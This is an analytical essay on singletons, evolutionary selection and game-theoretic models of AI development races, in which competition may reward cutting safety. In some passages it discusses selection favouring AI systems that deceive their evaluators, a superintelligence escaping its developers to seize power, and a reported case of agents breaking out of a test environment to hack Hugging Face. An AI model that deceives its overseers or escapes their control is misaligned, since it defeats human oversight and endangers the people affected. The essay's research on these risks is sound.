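# Does the race to create a singleton select the wrong winner?

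## What is a singleton, and why would it end evolutionary competition?

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. That power can prevent any threat to its existence or supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. A singleton's supremacy has to extend to everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

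Very different arrangements meet this definition. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI far beyond human ability) that nobody could thwart. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the essay in which Bostrom argues that humanity may need a singleton, adds a stable alliance of leading powers. The most abstract candidate is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread until everyone obeys it. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate the whole of world society, it is a singleton without a ruler. All these forms can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better by acting together but each party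 has reason to act alone. A singleton could still contain many people and groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does today.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, mainly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This extrapolates from a trend towards larger units, which could also stop at three or four of them. A singleton might form slowly through treaties, or one party might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. Bostrom names AI as one technology that could produce such a lead. Whether it does would depend largely on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, a head start of a few months could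 be enough, while a slow one would give rivals time to catch up.

Arms races head Bostrom's list of the problems that a singleton could solve. Further down stands a less familiar one, evolutionary competition.

### The three conditions of selection

In a contest for power, selection is the process by which traits that help their bearers win become more common among those who hold power. This is a special case of a much more general process, which the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) described in *The Units of Selection*. He reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential success), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that produce that success (inheritance). Where all three hold, the population changes. Lewontin observes that cultural inheritance would serve just as well as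 genetic inheritance. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than either can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

A short formula, the Price equation, makes this exact. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets it out as follows. Let z be any trait, f the number of descendants that an individual leaves, and f̄ the average of f. Over one generation,

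change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z),

where z′ is the expected value of the trait among an individual's offspring, and the last average gives more weight to parents with more descendants. The first term is selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents. Small advantages add up quickly here. If one percent of a population leaves ten percent more descendants than the rest, and the trait passes on faithfully, that one percent becomes half the population in about 48 generations and more than 99 percent of it in a hundred.

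Economists have applied the same scheme to firms. In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) treat routines, the settled ways of working that hold a firm's know-how, as what the firm inherits from its own past. Firms look for better routines when the old ones give disappointing results, which corresponds to mutation, and the market does the selecting. Economists disagree about how far this process goes. Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, describes one school, going back to Milton Friedman, which holds that learning and competition leave only firms that behave as if they maximised profit. Many evolutionary economists object that the outcome depends on the path taken, so selection finds a local optimum at best.

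States fit the conditions more loosely. They differ in laws, armies and economic systems, and most of these carry over from one generation of citizens to the next. They also differ in how well they do. Bostrom notes that a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind, be invaded, lose its people to emigration, or reform itself on the model of a neighbour. But there are only some two hundred states, few ever disappear, and they can rewrite their institutions while they exist, so they resemble a breeding population only roughly.

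AI systems fit these conditions better. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects variation because armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, and inheritance because developers build each system from the code, data or behaviour of earlier ones. A very fast takeoff that left a single AI in charge would remove the variation, but Hendrycks thinks a gradual spread of many systems is more likely. There is now a good deal of evidence for the first two conditions. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the descent of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository where developers take published models and train them further. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings were on average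 more alike than parent and child, which suggests that changes come fast and run in a common direction. The comparison used the descriptions attached to the models (licence, language, task), so it is only weak evidence about how they behave. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a model trained on another model's output can take on that model's behavioural traits even when the output is unrelated to them in meaning, chiefly when both started out as the same model.

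*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small market built to observe differential success. Twenty AI agents, all running on the same model and differing only in their standing instructions, answered arithmetic problems for pay over 25 rounds. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, using a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one version of the market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In another, they paid for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Nobody told the agents the rules or how they were doing. Accuracy also rose, to 67 percent, in a control without payments or bankruptcies, so the rewording itself may account for part of the rise in the first market, though the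 control's rise was not statistically significant. The rewording cannot account for the fall in the second market, because accuracy in the control moved in the opposite direction.

Accuracy disappeared from that second market because it took tokens to produce and tokens cost money, even though the market did not penalize accuracy itself. Likewise, a trait that people value can vanish merely because it uses resources without benefiting its bearer.

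Researchers disagree about whether this kind of selection has begun to escape human control. Harris points out that people still decide which AI systems receive computing power, and so which lineages continue. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accordingly compare AI development to the domestication of animals in *The Selfish Machine*, though they grant that AI systems which reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Harris's model supports a version of this worry, since it implies that selection favours deception along with real ability if deceiving human evaluators helps a lineage to grow. But the dispute matters less to the case for a singleton because the companies that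 breed AI models also compete with each other. A company that breeds its models for a quality its customers will not pay for risks losing out to other companies.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom's 2004 essay argues that evolution's record of producing minds and culture is weaker evidence than it looks that evolution will go on producing good things. Even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, all observers would find themselves on the remaining planets, with a long history of progress behind them. Even a trend that was robust in the past may also reverse. The essay describes two scenarios in which this could happen while life grew ever more complex and intelligent.

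In the first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, people can "upload" themselves by scanning their brains and running them as software. Uploads can copy themselves and hire specialised modules for arithmetic, language and eventually running their own lives. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose ground to more efficient competitors. The result may be a rich and intricate economy in which no component is conscious. Bostrom compares such complexes to corporations and states, which most people value only instrumentally, for what they do for human beings, and not terminally, for their own sake. This economy would be full of things with instrumental value, but nobody would be there to benefit from them.

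In the second scenario, all work and no fun, beings remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humour, love, art, games and friendship were adaptive in the human past, but in future the fittest way to live might be constant drudgery. Bostrom takes this seriously because present comforts depend on economies growing faster than populations. They have done so for two centuries because people do not try to have as many children as they could, and children take years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost at once. A population that doubled in days would grow faster than any economy, and incomes would fall towards subsistence.

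Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as display, as the peacock's tail does, by advertising qualities that are hard to fake. Much display in nature helps animals choose mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need to do. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also supply the same information with fewer resources, and some display is simply wasteful.

Suppose we are heading toward one of these futures. Bostrom calls the agents who still have conscious lives and pursuits of their own "eudaemonic", and considers two ways to save them.

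The obvious option is to prevent the other kind from arising. Copying errors are not a major obstacle, since software can check every copy against the original. But new types also come from recombining modules, enhancing a mind, and ordinary growth and learning, and a society would have to forbid experiment altogether to prevent all of these. Even perfect copying would only set the second term of the Price equation to zero. Selection would still act on the variation already in the population, and some people alive today would surely copy themselves and give up leisure if it benefited them. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them.

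That leaves the first term, which traits lead to success. A society can change this, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, so that eudaemonic minds keep at least some niche in which they do best. It need not eliminate the others, many of whom would be harmless or useful. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that free individuals could preserve eudaemonic life simply by spending their own money on the lives they value. Property rights may fail against much more powerful agents, and values may drift over long periods. The survival of eudaemonic life is also a public good, which each person would like to see but would rather let others pay for.

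The singleton enters at the next step. Imagine that one country adopts such taxes and its rivals do not. Within its borders the country has changed the conditions of success, but it now produces less than it could, and selection reappears one level up, among countries. Biology has cases of this sort. In one mould that Lewontin describes, a mutant particle outgrows the normal kind inside the cell, yet a mould left with only the mutant dies, so selection among particles runs one way and selection among moulds the other. In Bostrom's case the upper level works against the good trait. Countries that aim single-mindedly at output pull ahead, and the eudaemonic country shrinks, disappears or drops its policy. It may drop it early, on seeing what is coming. (A long war among shifting coalitions might also end in a permanent alliance that protected its eudaemonic members, but at a much higher price.)

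A singleton would end evolutionary competition in the sense that it would have no outside rivals to outcompete it if it produced less than the maximum, and any competition inside it would happen on its terms. Firms, artists or whole regions may well still compete, but the singleton must prevent any internal challenger from growing strong enough to overturn those terms.

The argument is conditional. Bostrom does not claim that either bad future is the default, and says there is no strong reason to assume so or to assume the opposite. The step about local powers also holds only in the long run. How long that is depends on how large a disadvantage the good policy creates and how readily rivals can turn extra output into conquest. A country with a large lead, or one that is easy to defend, might sustain the policy for a very long time. Bostrom answers that the long run could be quite short among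 uploads, because they reproduce so fast.

Bostrom also says that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, above all the risk that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Invasion, emigration and the example of better neighbours now help correct bad states, but they all require other states, and under a singleton there are none. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance and control over minds might be stable for ever. The result would be value lock-in, a state in which one set of values, good or bad, controls the future and can no longer be changed. Ending competition would not in itself bring good values. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) on the whole prefers a future without Darwinian competition, but warns that a unified civilisation might still create suffering on an enormous scale, for instance by running simulations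 of evolving life.

So the outcome depends on the values of whoever is in charge when competition stops. The argument for a singleton covers what a power without rivals could do for the things people care about, but it barely covers what that power's values would be, and it leaves open who would gain the power and how. A world republic founded by treaty would have no rivals, and neither would a company whose AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, but they would have gained power in very different ways.

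## What does the objection from the race say, and which steps does it depend on?

Suppose that two companies are each a few months away from an AI that would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. One stops to test its system for half a year and the other does not. If the second company wins, evolutionary competition ends, as Bostrom's argument requires, but the power that ended it belongs to the company that skipped the tests. The objection from the race generalises this imaginary case. The contest to found a singleton is itself a competition in which some traits help and others hinder, so it may select for the very traits that a singleton ought to hold in check. The argument has seven steps:

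1. A singleton, if one forms, will arise through a race for power.
2. The contestants differ in traits that affect what they would do with that power.
3. The race rewards the harmful traits, such as recklessness or readiness to deceive.
4. There is enough selection in the race for those rewards to affect the outcome.
5. The selection reaches the winner's values, beyond its tactics.
6. Those values persist after victory.
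7. No better path is available.

If all seven hold, a singleton will probably fix the race's values in place of human ones.

### Where the argument could fail

The conclusion depends on every step, which makes the argument fragile. If each of the seven steps had an 80 percent chance of being true, and the steps were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21 percent. But most of the steps can be partly true. A race with mild selection would still tend to produce a slightly worse winner, and value lock-in could make that slight difference permanent.

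A singleton founded by consent would not need a race. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on how competition may shape the long-run future, describes how national elites might gradually hand power to international bodies. At present these bodies can mostly just offer or withhold help. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps states with civilian nuclear power and denies that help to states it finds are building weapons, but it cannot use force against them. Assadi thinks a world government would probably come from a mixture of consent and conquest. If so, the objection's first step would be partly true.

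The race might also end without a winner. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite analysts who expect that espionage will wipe out any lead, or that countermeasures will protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The United States could still cause a race by assuming that one exists. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach human-level AI first.

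The second step fails if all the serious contestants would govern in much the same way, since it would hardly matter which of them won. The third fails if caution helps a contestant to win. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, give civil aviation as an example. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed. But an airline suffers the consequences of a disaster while it still has rivals that can replace it. The winner of a race for a decisive strategic advantage might suffer no such consequences, because by the time its carelessness came to light nobody could replace it.

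Selection also needs repeated rounds, or many contestants, to have much effect. If one of three entrants wins by luck, the race has selected for very little. Assadi notes that technology now changes so quickly that the institutions best suited to one stage have no time to take over before the next begins. Rich societies can also afford costly choices. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that competitive pressure will increase again if growth and technological change slow down.

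The fifth step fails if the winner was ruthless only as a means and its goals have not changed, even if the race selects strongly for ruthless conduct. The sixth fails if the winner reconsiders its values, or if successors with better ones replace it. The seventh fails if people can found a singleton by a route that selects for better traits, or if they can do without one because states coordinate or because defence is so strong that each state can ignore its rivals. If only the seventh step fails, the objection still holds for races, but it becomes a reason to take the other route and no longer counts against singletons as such.

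### Filtering, adaptation and internalisation

A race can shape its winner through three channels, and Assadi's account of the spread of farming illustrates two of them. In filtering, the contestants stay the same and the race determines which of them win. Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over land. Many foragers died or moved away, and farmers took their place. In adaptation, contestants change their behaviour because the race rewards it, but their goals stay the same. Some foragers took up farming, presumably to survive and keep their land, goals they already had.

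In internalisation, behaviour that someone adopted in order to win becomes something they value for itself. Here Assadi's example is hypothetical: digital minds that compete for work might come to take more joy in it. A mind that works all day for fear of replacement has only adapted. If it would carry on after the competition had ended, because it now loves the work, it has internalised it. (Filtering could produce the same population, if employers simply made more copies of the minds that had enjoyed work from the start.)

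The Price equation separates the channels. Let z be how much a contestant values caution for its own sake. Filtering lowers the average of z through the covariance term, because contestants who value caution less do better. Internalisation lowers it through the second term, because the contestants themselves come to value caution less. Adaptation changes behaviour but not goals, so it leaves z unchanged. It can even weaken filtering. If contestants who value caution could copy any strategy their rivals use, as the strategy-stealing assumption holds, they would win just as often and the covariance would be zero. Filtering also requires contestants to differ at the outset, whereas adaptation and internalisation could change contestants who all started out the same. So the second step of the argument matters only for filtering.

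Filtering, adaptation and internalisation also need different remedies. Changing who can enter and who can win, for instance by licensing developers or keeping computing power from reckless ones, helps against filtering but does little against adaptation. If a company replaces a reckless director with a careful one, the new director will feel the same pressure from rivals. Rules that bind every contestant would remove the pressure, and the old behaviour might then return, since the goals behind it never changed. Ending the race may come too late to undo internalisation, because the winner no longer wants to go back. Somebody would have to protect its values during the race or restore them afterwards. Hendrycks recommends a remedy for each: culling unsafe AI agents, cooperation among companies and nations to end the competitive pressure, and careful design of the agents' own motivations.

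### A future that almost nobody would have chosen

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The standard is what the dominant actors would have chosen if they could have decided deliberately before the competition began. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone somewhat dissatisfied, as well as competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections and many markets. An evolutionary future need not be bad, since the definition concerns only whether anyone would have chosen it.

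In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi adds that the test is applied from the earlier time, looking forward. The inhabitants of almost any future will probably find their own world reasonable, because most arrangements work better when the people living under them want them. By the same reasoning, a singleton's satisfaction with its own values would be no evidence that the race had left those values intact.

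Competition could produce such a future in two ways. If technology stopped changing, one set of practices might remain advantageous indefinitely, and anyone who gave it up would be at a disadvantage. Or competition could change what actors value before anyone can stop the competition. People might then end it and choose freely, but they would be choosing by values it had already altered. The objection from the race applies this second mechanism to the founders of a singleton.

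The historical evidence for the mechanism is thin. Competition plausibly explains how farming spread, and early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. But early farmers left no record of what they wanted, so farming is a reasonable example of competition imposing a way of life and a much weaker example of competition changing people's terminal values.

### Natural selection or domestication?

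Hendrycks bases the claim that competition rewards harmful traits on an argument about which AI agents would spread. The argument compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed never to get caught breaking it. The second has every option the first has and more, so it should do better over time, and so should the companies that use it. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it to. This is a claim about behaviour, so it does not by itself support the fifth step, which is about values.

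In an appendix, Hendrycks answers the obvious reply that people decide which AI systems to build by arguing that competition constrains those decisions. A developer who selects against a selfish trait may end up with a less competitive agent, and somebody else will build the fitter one. Developers therefore select the systems that keep them in business, which may not be the ones they would choose without competition. Because artificial selection under competition works like natural selection, Hendrycks concludes that nearly all industrial AI development can be seen as natural selection.

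According to Boudry and Friederich, this argument switches between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions cover both deliberate breeding and blind selection, but blind selection is the kind that typically produces selfish creatures. Dogs meet all three conditions, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that domestication depends on who controls reproduction, and that people still control it for AI. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

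In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios, but they find the comparison with farm animals too comforting. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* One is that farmers select for things like milk or fur, which do not affect their control over the animal, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, and human control depends on humans having more of it than what they control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak, because a chess program can only move pieces, while developers now build agents that write and run code on other people's computers.

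Another objection is that markets can select for speed over safety. Boudry answers that the resulting harm would come from human intentions such as profit-making, as it does with addictive cigarettes, rather than from blind evolution. The domestication reply gives good reason to doubt that market competition will by itself make AI systems selfish. But the objection from the race does not assume that it will, because the wrong company could win with fully domesticated systems. Boudry's one piece of evidence about how competition affects the companies is that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure how well a model behaves as people intend. Boudry takes this as a sign that competition rewards such behaviour. How far the scores can be trusted depends on whether the tests detect rare failures, which Müller and colleagues doubt.

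### A person, an institution or an AI

How well the steps hold depends on who wins. If the winner is a single person, such as a dictator or the head of a company, the race probably acts mainly through filtering, because most people reach such positions with their characters largely formed. Persistence is the weak step in this case, since, as Assadi observes, values change in human societies partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Greatly extended lifespans could remove that check, as could AI systems that kept enforcing the winner's wishes after death.

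An institution can adapt quickly by changing its rules, but it is less clear what its terminal values would be. One plausible way for it to internalise a behaviour is through a change of staff. A company that began cutting corners under pressure may hire and promote people who see nothing wrong with it, so that few of those in charge want to stop when the pressure lifts. Because an institution's members come and go, its values are in some respects easier to change than one person's, though some political constitutions have long outlived the people who wrote them.

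Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence could escape its developers and take for itself the dominant position that a state had hoped to win. The race would then have selected among developers, but the AI would hold power, and its values might differ from theirs. A hurried team might build an AI with aims that nobody intended. The wrong winner would then come to power through error, not because the race had selected the AI for ruthlessness.

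In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry denies that present systems have values of the relevant sort. He argues that their "goals" are narrow targets that depend on context, that they have no sense of self or drive to survive, and that they do nothing unless asked. Readers responded by citing a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Those agents were clearly pursuing something over many steps, but the incident does not show that they wanted anything for its own sake.

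If an AI did have lasting values, it could persist more easily than any human winner. It need not age, and it could copy itself and correct errors in the copies. Assadi mentions that these features would also let people reset an AI to an earlier version if its goals had drifted. They would have to do so while they still had power over it, because an AI that had become the singleton could stop them.

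## Do races to build powerful AI reward teams that neglect safety?

The objection's third step is that the race rewards harmful traits, and the one researchers have modelled most is neglect of safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that advanced AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so teams willing to disregard it may finish first. That would be filtering, but a race could also produce a careless winner through adaptation, by making every team less careful. Formal models of AI races strongly support adaptation. Most of them allow little or no filtering, because their teams all want the same things.

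### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

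Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the team in second place. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

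The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level of safety at which it still wins, or full safety if Δ is at least e. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 1, it accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to 60 percent.

The calculation is different if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

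| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the table, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, except that adding teams reduces the risk at higher values of μ if teams know only their own capability. In that case the weak teams cut safety, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

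Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. This may be partly due to how the model picks a winner. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, argues that the result arises because a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory when everyone's capability is known. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes this change in a team's chances more gradual. Luck would probably do the same in a real race, even among well-informed teams, so information may be less harmful than the table suggests.

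Teams can also agree to lower the stakes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a promise by every company, made before the race, to give away a share of any extremely large profits. If they pledge half, and each company regards a donation to good causes as 20 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls in effect to 0.56, and a leader with an advantage of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36. The winner would still have to keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

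### Does the careless team win?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the most capable team always wins. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety, so capability decides the race. When they know everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay in front. When they know only their own, more capable teams take more care and the most capable still wins, so the winner is at least as careful as any other team. All teams have the same preferences, so the race can't select for those that care less about safety, and all of the risk in the table comes from teams adapting to the race.

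The derivation suggests that if the teams' preferences differed, the losing team's enmity would determine how much risk the winner took. The enmity in the inequality above is the second team's, because that is the team the leader has to discourage. A leader that could accept defeat would therefore still have to cut its safety if its rival could not.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. Each player decides how tightly to restrain a dangerous technology. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restraints, and if there is no catastrophe, looser players have better odds in the contest that follows. A player who is more careful than the loosest rival therefore lowers their own odds of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restraint.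 How low that level goes depends on the player who values victory most. All players then have the same chance of winning, so the most reckless player gains no advantage from lowering everyone's restraints. The strategy-stealing assumption holds fully in this model, and the race does not filter out careful players because they adapt completely.

In Polborn's model, players can run a large risk of catastrophe even when they fear it far more than they want to win. Take a case where catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, and risk rises steadily as players loosen their restraints. In the safest equilibrium, two players run a 7 percent risk of catastrophe if loosening restraints helps moderately in the contest, and a 42 percent risk if it helps a great deal.

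The race starts to filter teams when keeping up costs money. In a variant Polborn mentions, players have to invest money to advance the technology. Those who care much less about winning may stop short of the leader's level, and so win less often. But a team can care about winning without having bad values. One team may be desperate to win because it wants to rule, and another because it is convinced its rival would rule badly. Both have high enmity in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues, and the race would favour both, although only the first is an obvious danger as a singleton.

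A team's position in the race can have a similar effect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they consider the catastrophe terrible enough. Both race if they fear defeat more, especially when they are nearly level. Under some conditions, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. In a case that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the front-runner expects to win anyway and pauses to make its system safe, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and keeps racing. If the gamble succeeds, the less careful state wins. But the two states in the model differ only in capability, and each would have done the same in the other's place, so the laggard's win tells us little about its values.

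### How far would safety fall?

In *AI races*, an unpublished note, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that competing companies are unlikely to reach an equilibrium with very low safety, because all of them have better options than a probable disaster. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or make an enforceable agreement about part of their work, such as one to publish their safety research.

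The 2018 forum post makes a similar argument more precise. In a race between two teams, a team should move resources from safety to speed only if

A team gains from a small cut in safety if the proportional fall in the chance that its AI is safe, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the proportional loss in expected value if the rival wins instead.

As safety falls, each further cut removes a larger share of the expected value of winning. Lowering the chance that a team's AI is safe from 50 to 49 percent reduces that value by a fiftieth, while lowering it from 2 to 1 percent halves it. If the chance of winning changes smoothly with safety, further cuts stop benefiting the team well before safety reaches zero.

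The right side can even be negative. For example, a team might value its own safe AI at 1 and its rival's safe AI at 0.8. Its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and the more cautious rival's has a 90 percent chance. Because its rival is careful, the team can expect 0.72 from losing and only 0.5 from winning, so it should slow down.

How convincing this is depends on whether one team's restraint reduces the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so losing to a careful rival is fairly safe. In Polborn's model, any player can cause one, so if one player has dropped all restraint, the others prevent nothing by holding back. It is therefore always an equilibrium for every player to be totally reckless, though Polborn thinks players would more naturally settle on the safest equilibrium available. Today several companies run advanced systems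 at the same time, which looks more like Polborn's case. A race is also a coordination problem, so some of Ord's better options would need someone to enforce them.

### More firms, and races that nobody wants

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe.

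The model also has a critical market size, below which firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The critical size also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

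*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models the race to AGI and concludes that it stops only if the racers themselves have to bear the losses from ruin, for instance through legal liability.

Polborn's earlier model has the opposite result, with the risk highest when there are two competitors. In the example above, where looseness helps a great deal, the risk falls from 42 percent with two players to 32 percent with five. This is because a small loosening is less likely to decide the contest when there are four rivals, while a player loses just as much by dying however many others die. The danger comes from the single loosest player in the earlier model and from how the whole industry splits its resources in the later one. Whether merging AI companies would help therefore depends on which model is closer to the truth.

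### When rivals can watch each other

In several of these models, each team makes its choice once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Their top speed is 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances.

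Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race ahead from the point where capability and safety are level. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are possible. For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

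A racing firm advances faster than a pacing firm by 1 − g. If both race, each firm's profits rise by α per unit of its own extra progress and fall by β per unit of its rival's. Below the lower cutoff, this net gain outweighs the danger, so the firms prefer racing together to pacing together. If one firm will race regardless, the other loses α for every unit of progress it gives up, so only a greater hazard makes slowing down worthwhile.

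Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Firms with the same goals may therefore race in one case and hold back in another. Racing does not prove that companies are reckless, because each may be racing only because it expects the others to.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. If firms see a rival's progress only after a delay L, a firm can race in secret and build a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone responds. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it. In the older model, where information makes races more dangerous, teams learn how close their rivals are before making a single decision. Here, firms can use information to catch a rival breaking a truce, so the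 two findings don't really conflict.

Secrecy could also bring filtering back. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are alike, but if one were more willing than the other to break its word, a long delay would let it take a lasting lead, and the race would select for dishonesty.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

Even without a prize for being first, firms might develop AI too fast to be safe, because they prefer earlier profits and ignore the harm that their own disasters would do to other firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these motives from the race to be first.

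Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard during takeoff. If a common rule sets the speed for all N labs, delay is worthwhile as long as V is at least r, the monthly discount rate. The contest plays no part in this comparison, since one of the labs will win the prize at any common speed. A lab acting alone counts only one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds, and it also loses ground to its rivals when it waits. It accepts the delay only if

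V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan's main case has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The common rule then requires a hazard reduction of 0.25 percent for each month of delay, and a racing lab requires 8.3 percent.

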